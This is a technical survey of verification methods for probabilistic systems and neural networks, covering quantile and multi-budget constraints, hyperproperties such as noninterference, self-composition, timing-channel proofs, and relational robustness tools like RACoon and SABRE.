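For the 99.999% quantile in the airport example, with n = 3, p = 0.1 and k = 20 minutes, this bound is 690,840 minutes, or about 16 months, while the true answer is 50 minutes. Binary search in steps of 5 minutes still needs only 18 checks. Starting at 5 minutes, doubling the budget until one passes, and then searching below that budget takes eight checks in total.

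Simulation can estimate all the quantiles of an outcome together. By an inequality that Budde and colleagues use, the 18,400 runs that estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence also estimate Pr(X ≤ v) that closely for every v at the same time. The analyst can therefore check any number of quantile limits on one party's delay with the same runs, and needs more runs only for additional parties.

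Model size hardly matters for this method. On a model with 17 billion states, Budde and colleagues estimated a 30% quantile as 10. The interval was 9 to 11 after 100 runs and 10 to 11 after 1,000.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, approximate the whole distribution of X without simulation. They calculate the averages of X, X², X³ and so on, each by solving a system of linear equations, and then fit a mixture of standard distributions to them. They can use the fitted distribution to check every limit on X, and the rewards don't have to be whole numbers.

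In one example, a drone uses 7.51 units of energy per flight on average, with a standard deviation of 4.91. Few flights use close to the average, because the distribution has separate peaks above and below it. The average and standard deviation alone guarantee only that at least half of the flights use at most 12.42 units, which is far too weak to prove a limit on the 95% quantile.

### Totals, maxima and counts

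A quantile constraint that combines several parties' outcomes on the same run doesn't split into separate checks. Both scheduler policies serve A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.90, but the quantiles of the number of parties served differ between the two policies.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serving 0, 1 or 2 parties | 0.10, 0, 0.90 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 |
| 5% quantile of the number served | 0 | 1 |
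| 15% quantile of the number served | 2 | 1 |

Only policy 2 satisfies "the 5% quantile is at least 1", and only policy 1 satisfies "the 15% quantile is at least 2". By the same-results test, separate checks on A and B can't decide either constraint.

Totals behave similarly. Suppose A and B each wait 1 minute on most runs but 60 minutes with some small probability. Their long delays may always occur on the same runs, or they may never do so.

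| Probability of a long delay, for each party | Each party's 95% quantile | 95% quantile of the total, delays together | 95% quantile of the total, delays never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 0.06 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 61 minutes |

If the delays never coincide, the sum of the separate quantiles is far too low in the first row (2 minutes) and far too high in the second (120 minutes). The quantile of a total can therefore be above or below the sum of the quantiles.

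Limiting the 95% quantile of the maximum of several delays to 10 minutes is a joint probability constraint, because the maximum is at most 10 minutes exactly when every delay is. Dividing the allowed failure probability among the parties also gives a sufficient condition for a limit on their total delay. If each of two parties has a 97.5% quantile of at most 10 minutes, their total delay is at most 20 minutes with probability at least 0.95.

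The exact check is often easier for a total than for a maximum. Like the override limit, a 10-minute limit on the total delay of five parties needs only 12 counter states. If the limit is on the longest delay and the parties wait at the same time, the product may have to record each party's delay separately, in up to 11⁵ + 1 = 161,052 combinations.

Some parties may prefer to limit the average over the worst 5% of runs, called the conditional value at risk. Unlike the quantile, this average doesn't jump at ties. When the probability of a long delay rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the 95% quantile goes from 1 minute to 60, while the average goes from 48.2 minutes to 60. Budde and colleagues show that simulation can estimate this average as precisely as desired, which is not always possible for a quantile.

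This average also gives a one-sided rule for totals. On the 5% of runs where the total delay is highest, A's average delay is at most its average over its own worst 5%, and the same holds for B. The worst-5% average of the total is therefore at most the sum of the worst-5% averages for A and B. If that sum is within the limit on the total, the total passes. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

### Several budgets

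*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies percentile queries, which are lists of quantile limits on several costs. For example, a traveller may want to arrive within one time limit on half of all trips, arrive within a longer one on 95% of trips, and stay below a fuel limit on half of them. For a fixed policy, each limit is a separate threshold constraint. A requirement to stay within several budgets on the same run is instead a joint probability constraint, so checking it exactly needs a product with all the counters.

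Randour and colleagues also must track all the counters together when they search for a policy, even if the constraints are separate, because the best next action can depend on every total so far. The following table gives the number of product states for a chain or Markov decision process with 1,000 states and a budget of 100 for each cost.

| Number of costs | Fixed policy, separate checks | Search for a policy |
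|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| 2 | 204,000 | 10.4 million |
| 3 | 306,000 | 1.06 billion |
| 4 | 408,000 | 108 billion |

Haase and Kiefer give a small example of why the policy has to track the total cost. A system first incurs a cost of 1 or 3, with probability 0.5 each. It then chooses between a safe action that costs 3 and a risky one that costs 6 or 1, again with probability 0.5 each. The budget is 5. Always taking the safe action, or always the risky one, keeps the system within budget with probability 0.5. Taking the safe action after a cost of 1 and the risky one after a cost of 3 raises that probability to 0.75. This policy stores the total in its memory, so when an analyst later checks it, the induced chain already contains the counter.

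The search is also harder in theory. Haase and Kiefer prove that it is PSPACE-complete for models without cycles, even with a single budget. For models with cycles and constraints that combine several limits on one total (such as "between 100 and 200"), it is EXP-complete, so every method takes exponential time on some models. Only "or" is easier to handle in a search than in a check of a fixed policy. As Randour and colleagues note, some policy satisfies X or Y exactly when some policy satisfies X or some policy satisfies Y, so separate searches are enough.

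Machine learning avoids listing all the combinations by giving the remaining budgets to the policy as inputs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for policies trained on recorded data, with one budget per cost, but its guarantee covers expected totals, not quantiles. It estimates the lowest achievable total for each cost separately and treats a state as safe if every estimate fits its budget. This can be too optimistic, because the policy that stays within one budget may exceed another.

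Checking a policy and searching for one differ most in difficulty when costs can be negative, for instance because a system can earn money back. Randour and colleagues consider four such costs and require every final total to be at most zero with probability 1. They prove that no program can decide in every case whether a suitable policy exists, because the totals can encode the memory of an arbitrary computer program. If the policy is fixed and has finite memory, the analyst only has to confirm that the system finishes with probability 1 and then check, for each cost separately, that no route to the end has a total above zero. Standard graph algorithms do this in polynomial time.

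## Constraints that relate one run to another

Suppose an AI system answers questions from party A and holds private data that belongs to party B. B requires that this data never change what A receives. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the system meets this requirement, because the answer might have been different with other data. An analyst has to compare the run with another one in which A asks the same question but B's data differs.

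A constraint on how several runs compare is a relational constraint. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general definition. A linear-time constraint is a set of allowed runs, while a relational constraint is a set H of allowed sets of runs. The policy π satisfies it when

Runs(π) ∈ H.

For B's requirement, H contains every set of runs in which any two with the same questions from A also have the same answers to A.

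Another relational constraint requires similar inputs to get similar decisions. For example, two loan applications that differ by a few dollars of income should get nearly the same interest rate, and checking this requires comparing both applications. Given tolerances ε and δ, the constraint requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most ε, their decisions differ by at most δ.

The definition is broad enough to include linear-time constraints, because Runs(π) ⊆ C means that Runs(π) is one of the subsets of C. It also includes a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples. An analyst can check that limit by computing a single expected value, without comparing any runs, but cannot check B's requirement this way.

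### Why checks on single runs are not enough

Suppose two systems have one run each. In the first, B's data is 0 and A receives "yes". In the second, B's data is 1 and A receives "no" to the same question. Each system satisfies B's requirement because it has no second run to compare. A system with both runs breaks the requirement, because the answer A receives changes with B's data.

A linear-time constraint C can't accept both small systems and reject the combined one. If C allows the only run of each small system, it allows both runs of the combined system, so the combined system satisfies C too. The same holds for a list of linear-time constraints, because the list is equivalent to a single one, their intersection. If both small systems satisfy the list, so does the combined system, even though it violates B's requirement. Therefore no list of linear-time constraints, even an infinite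 one, is equivalent to B's requirement.

The two small systems differ in B's data, which the policy doesn't control, but the argument also works for policies in the same world model. Let B's data be 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, and let A always ask the same question.

| Policy | Answer if B's data is 0 | Answer if B's data is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes |
| Always no | no | no |
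| Revealing | yes | no |
| Coin | yes or no, by a fair toss | yes or no, by a fair toss |

The always-yes and always-no policies satisfy B's requirement. Together, their possible runs cover all four combinations of data and answer, so any linear-time constraint that both policies satisfy allows all four. The revealing policy therefore satisfies that constraint too, even though its answers fully reveal B's data to A.

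### Lists of relational constraints still split

We can still check a list of relational constraints one constraint at a time, because a policy π satisfies both H₁ and H₂ exactly when Runs(π) is in H₁ and Runs(π) is in H₂. The proof only rules out deciding a single relational constraint by looking at one run at a time.

*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) distinguishes these constraints by how many runs an analyst has to look at together. An analyst can check a linear-time constraint one run at a time, but has to check B's requirement one pair of runs at a time. Other constraints require looking at three, four or more runs together.

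### Policies that answer at random

B's requirement also rejects some harmless policies, such as the coin policy. That policy can answer "yes" on one run and "no" on another, which breaks the rule that the same question always gets the same answer, but A learns nothing about B's data from a coin toss. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a program with the same problem, and expresses the security of such programs with a constraint that combines "every run" and "some run".

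The usual version is generalized noninterference. In Clarkson and Schneider's formulation, for any two possible runs there must be a third possible run that combines B's data from one with everything A sees in the other. The coin policy passes because all four combinations of data and answer are possible. The revealing policy fails because no run combines the data 0 with the answer "no".

Every run of the revealing policy is also a possible run of the coin policy, so a change that only removes possible runs can turn a pass on generalized noninterference into a fail. This can't happen with linear-time constraints or with rules about every pair of runs, because if all the runs or pairs are allowed, so are the remaining ones. If further training only removes possible runs, earlier passes on those constraints are still valid, but analysts have to repeat the check of generalized noninterference.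 Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. If a programmer narrows this to "always output the secret bit", the system leaks the secret.

Generalized noninterference also ignores how likely the runs are. A policy that gives the revealing answer with probability 0.99 and the opposite answer with probability 0.01 passes because all four runs are possible, although A can guess B's data almost perfectly. To rule this out, B can require that A receive "yes" with the same probability whatever the data is. Analysts can calculate the probability separately for each value of the data and then compare the results, as with fairness limits. This policy fails because the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

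### What two parties can learn together

Suppose B also wants to keep the data from a third party, C. On each run the system tosses a fair coin and tells A the result. It tells C the same result if B's data is 0 and the opposite result if the data is 1. A and C each see only a fair coin toss, whatever B's data is, so generalized noninterference holds for each of them. But if A and C compare results, they learn B's data with certainty.

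Another policy could give A and C the results of two independent tosses, and then they would learn nothing even together. The two policies give the same results on every separate check for A and for C, so by the same-results test, those checks can't determine whether A and C could find out B's data by cooperating. B has to add a constraint that treats A and C as one observer.

The stricter rule, that the same questions always get the same answers, can be checked separately for A and C. If A's and C's questions together determine A's answer and also determine C's answer, they determine both answers. The rule applies to every pair of runs, and two conditions hold together for every pair exactly when each holds for every pair, just as with single runs. Separate checks aren't enough for generalized noninterference because it requires that a matching run exist, and the run that matches what A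 sees may not match what C sees.

### Checking pairs of runs by self-composition

An analyst can check a constraint on pairs of runs by self-composition, which means building a model that contains two copies of the system. Each state of the new model is a pair of states (s, t), one for each copy, and both copies move at every step. A run of the new model is then a pair of runs of the original, so a relational constraint on the original becomes a linear-time constraint on the new model.

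For B's requirement, the two copies may start with different data from B. A monitor compares A's questions and answers across the two copies. If A's questions differ, the monitor stops comparing, because B's requirement doesn't cover such pairs. If the questions have been the same so far and the answers differ, it moves to "broken". B's requirement holds exactly when the doubled model can never reach "broken". This monitor treats a late answer as a different answer. If B's requirement allows differences in timing, the monitor has to remember the answers that one copy has given and the other hasn't, which takes more states.

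*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the same construction for systems with variables, where each copy has its own variables. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the construction works with k copies for every relational constraint whose violations always show up in the finite beginnings of at most k runs.

The cost depends mainly on the number of copies. If the original chain has N states, k copies have up to Nᵏ.

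| Runs compared at a time | States if N = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 million |
| 3 | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) |

Storing one byte per state takes 100 megabytes for pairs and a terabyte for triples. If swapping the two runs doesn't affect the constraint, the analyst needs each pair in only one order, which leaves about 50 million pairs. The analyst can also leave out pairs in which A's questions have already differed.

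The number of copies of the model a check needs depends on how many runs the constraint compares, not on how many constraints there are. A hundred constraints on pairs of runs need a hundred checks of the doubled model, not one model with 200 copies. The policy also doesn't have to run again for each pair. The largest stored chain for Gross's bridge network has about 28,000 states, and a computer can form all 388 million pairs of different states from it.

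### Constraints on more than two runs

Clarkson and Schneider use secret sharing as an example of a constraint that needs more copies. A system stores a secret in k parts, and anyone with all k parts can reconstruct it. Each run may output one part, but the runs together must never output all of them.

When a secret is split into three parts, checking pairs of runs isn't enough. One system can output parts 1 and 2, another parts 1 and 3, and another parts 2 and 3, with each part on a separate run. All three keep the secret safe. A fourth system that can output any of the three parts gives the secret away. But every pair of its runs also occurs in one of the safe systems, so it satisfies any constraint on pairs that they all satisfy. If there is no limit on the number of parts, no fixed number of copies is enough.

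For constraints like generalized noninterference, no number of copies is enough on its own. To prove a violation, the analyst has to show that a certain third run doesn't exist, which means ruling out every possible run. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the complexity of such checks for models without probabilities. Checking a fixed constraint on all pairs or all triples of runs takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Checking a constraint of the form "for every run there is another run" is PSPACE-complete in the size of the model. Each further switch between "every" and "some" makes the problem exponentially harder. The difficulty grows much less if the model has no cycles.

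One practical method treats a constraint of the form "for every run there is another run" as a game. An opponent builds a run one step at a time, and a player has to build a matching run at the same pace. If the player has a winning strategy, the constraint holds. But the player can lose even when the constraint holds, because the right first step can depend on something the opponent does much later. Researchers have made the method complete by giving the player extra variables that predict the opponent's future steps.

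### Grouping runs by public data

Sometimes an analyst can avoid comparing pairs of runs. *Decomposition Instead of Self-Composition for Proving the Absence of Timing Channels* (Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a program's running time reveals secrets. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes longer when more of the guess's first characters are right, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. The constraint is that any two runs with the same public input take about the same time, even if their secrets differ.

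They divide the runs into groups, which may overlap, and check two conditions:

1. Any two runs with the same public input are together in at least one group.
2. Each group has a function f of the public input such that every run in the group takes f(public input) steps, give or take a constant c.

The second condition is about single runs, so ordinary tools can check it. The two conditions are sufficient because two runs with the same public input are in the same group, and both of their times are within c of the same number, so the times differ by at most 2c. Runs with different public inputs don't need to be compared.

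One example is a login program that always compares the whole guess with the password, even after finding a wrong character. It first looks up the user name, which the example treats as public, and stops after 8 instructions if the name is unknown. Otherwise, it takes between 19n + 10 and 23n + 10 instructions, where n is the length of the guess. No single narrow range covers all the runs, but there is one for unknown names and another for known names. For guesses of up to 100 characters, the times for known names are always within 210 instructions of 21n. The program is safe against an attacker who can't notice differences of this size.

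The first condition is that the groups depend only on public data. Without it, someone could group the runs of the password check that stops early by how much of the guess is right, and each group would have a narrow range of times. But two runs with the same guess and different passwords could then fall into different groups, and the leak would go unnoticed.

Antonopoulos and colleagues tested their tool, Blazer, on small Java programs. The introduction mentions 25 programs, but the results list 24, of which 12 are safe and 12 have a known leak. Blazer proved all 12 safe programs safe, in 0.21 to 6.54 seconds each. For 11 of the other 12, it found two sets of paths that depend on the secret and take different times, but a person still has to find inputs that follow these paths. Searching for a leak took much longer than proving safety, almost nine hours in one case, because the number of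 possible groups of paths grows quickly with the number of branches in the program.

### Why this doesn't contradict the proof

Antonopoulos and colleagues decide a relational constraint with checks on single runs. This is compatible with the proof about the two small systems, which shows only that no single list works for all policies, because their function f depends on the program. For the always-yes policy, an analyst can check that every answer is "yes", and for the always-no policy that every answer is "no". Each check proves that B's data has no influence, but the two checks are different linear-time constraints. The analyst therefore has to look at the policy first and then find a list that suits it. If the analyst can't find one, the verdict is "unknown".

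For a policy that never answers at random, the list of reference answers is easy to build. The analyst runs the policy once per question with made-up data for B and stores the answers. Suppose A can ask 1,000 questions and B's data can have 1,000 values, which gives a million combinations. The analyst compares the policy's answer in each combination with the stored answer to the same question. If they all match, any two answers to the same question also match each other. This takes a million comparisons, while comparing all pairs with the same question would take about 500 million.

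This also helps with monitoring a live system. As Finkbeiner explains, a monitor for a relational constraint generally has to store the runs it has seen and compare each new run with them. After a million sessions, that is about 500 billion pairs. If the constraint is that the same question must always get the same answer, the monitor only needs to store one answer per question and compare each new answer with it.

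### Similar inputs instead of equal ones

Grouping helps less with the constraint that similar inputs get similar decisions. Applicants with incomes of $50,000 and $50,100 may count as similar, and so may applicants with $50,100 and $50,200. If all similar applicants had to share a group, chains of such pairs would put everyone in one group.

Overlapping groups avoid this. If income is measured in units of 100 dollars and ε is 1 unit, the analyst can make one group for incomes from 0 to 2, one for 1 to 3, one for 2 to 4, and so on. Any two incomes that differ by at most 1 share at least one group. The analyst then checks that the decisions in each group differ by at most δ, which requires comparing only the highest and lowest.

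This check is stricter than the constraint, because a group also contains incomes that are 2 units apart. If the interest rate changes by exactly δ for each unit of income, the policy satisfies the constraint, but its decisions within a group differ by up to 2δ and the check fails. Narrower groups reduce the problem. If the groups are 1.1 units wide and start every 0.1 units, there are ten times as many of them, but the check fails only if the rate changes by more than δ over some range of 1.1 units.

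The number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of features. If one feature needs 100 groups, two need 10,000 and ten need 10²⁰. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so researchers who check neural networks for such constraints need other methods.

### One disturbance for many inputs

Most checks of neural networks take one input at a time and determine whether any small disturbance, such as a slight change in the brightness of an image's pixels, can make the network misclassify it. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) study an attacker who has to use the same disturbance for many images, much as a faulty camera distorts every picture in the same way. They ask how many of the images the network still classifies correctly under the worst shared disturbance.

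Banerjee and Singh point out that two images may each have a disturbance that fools the network, although no single disturbance fools it on both. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the disturbance be a number d between −0.08 and 0.08. The network's margin on an image is positive if it classifies the image correctly and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the margins on two images are

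0.05 − d and 0.05 + d.

If d = 0.08, the network misclassifies one image, and if d = −0.08, it misclassifies the other. Separate checks therefore find that it can fail on each image, so they guarantee nothing. But the two margins always add up to 0.10, so at least one of them is positive for every d, and the network gets at least one image right.

The requirement that every disturbance leave at least one image correctly classified is an "or" inside "for every run", so separate checks can't settle it when they all fail. Adding the images' margins plays the same role as the weights in the certificates for multi-objective searches. Banerjee and Singh's tool, RACoon, replaces the network's margins with simpler linear lower bounds and gives each image a weight. It adjusts the weights and bounds together to raise the minimum weighted sum as far as it can. If that minimum isn't negative, no single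 disturbance fools the network on all the images.

RACoon first checks each image separately and sets aside those on which no disturbance can fool the network. Analyzing every group of the remaining images would be ideal, but 20 images form more than a million groups, so RACoon picks at most about ten promising images and analyzes only small groups of them.

The table shows the proportion of images that the network provably classifies correctly under the worst shared disturbance, with the average time in brackets. Banerjee and Singh averaged ten tests, each using 20 images of handwritten digits or 10 small photographs. The middle method bounds each run separately and uses only the fact that the inputs share a disturbance. The allowed disturbance differs between the rows.

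| Images and training | Separate checks | Relating the inputs only | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 38.5% (0.01 s) | 48.0% (2.65 s) | 54.0% (5.20 s) |
| Digits, robust training | 69.0% (0.02 s) | 69.0% (0.99 s) | 85.5% (2.68 s) |
| Photographs, standard training | 52.0% (0.02 s) | 55.0% (3.46 s) | 58.0% (7.22 s) |
| Photographs, robust training | 17.0% (0.02 s) | 17.0% (2.76 s) | 39.0% (6.76 s) |

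In the top row, RACoon guarantees about three more correct digits out of 20 than separate checks do. It takes about 500 times as long, but still only five seconds. All the percentages are lower bounds, so the network's true accuracy under the worst disturbance may be higher.

In another test, the images showed a string of 20 binary digits, and Banerjee and Singh calculated how many the network could misread under a disturbance common to all the images. For one network, separate checks gave an upper limit of 12 misread digits, and their method, RACoon, gave 3. If the network must never misread more than 5 of the 20, separate checks return "unknown" and RACoon returns a pass. Banerjee and Singh say RACoon doesn't scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

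### Comparing two copies of a neural network

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the constraint that similar inputs get similar decisions. The method uses two copies of the network, as in self-composition, and also tracks the difference between their corresponding neurons.

Each neuron in these networks turns its input x into max(0, x). If the two copies receive inputs x and x′ at the same neuron, the difference between their outputs is always between 0 and x − x′. RaVeN, an earlier tool, approximates this rule with two straight lines, which are much easier to calculate with. If x − x′ can be anything from −1 to 1, the lines allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when x and x′ are equal, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. Such errors can build up from layer to layer until RaVeN reports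 a violation that doesn't exist.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, first runs RaVeN. If this doesn't settle the problem, SABRE chooses a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ x′ and x ≤ x′. In each case the straight lines match the rule for output differences exactly, so the error at x = x′ disappears. SABRE keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found two real inputs that break the constraint, or run out of time. It chooses the next neuron by estimating which split would tighten the final result the most.

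Older methods split on whether the input of one neuron in one copy is positive or negative. In an example with a tiny network, one such split limited the difference between the two copies' outputs to between −0.15 and 0.15. One split on a difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

Fukuda and colleagues tested the methods on 817 problems. The three right-hand columns of the table count only problems that RaVeN had not already solved.

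| Task | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splitting single neurons | Added by splitting differences, neurons chosen at random | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Small photographs | 158 | 10 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 23 | 9 | 33 |
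| Total | 817 | 115 | 98 | 116 | 204 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. The other 498 remained "unknown" within the time limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem. The extra solutions also took much longer. On the collision-avoidance problems, RaVeN averaged about 3 seconds and SABRE about 86.

On the small photographs, SABRE did worse overall than the older method of splitting single neurons, but the result depended on ε, the largest difference between inputs that count as similar. When ε was 1/256 of the brightness range, splitting single neurons solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At 2/256 they solved 11 and 10, and at 3/256 they solved 4 and 8. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when the inputs are very close, the differences between the copies are already small, so splitting on them gains little. The network for photographs also has unusually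 many neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative.

Splitting on differences cannot make the calculation exact, because within each case the output difference can still be anything between 0 and x − x′. SABRE may therefore fail to prove a true constraint even with unlimited time. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of splitting but haven't yet worked out when to switch between them.

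The constraints in these tests are also weaker than requiring similar decisions for every pair of similar inputs. For digits and photographs, no pixel in either input could differ from one given image by more than 12/256 of the brightness range. A pass doesn't cover pairs of similar images outside that range. The largest network had 9,518 neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has.
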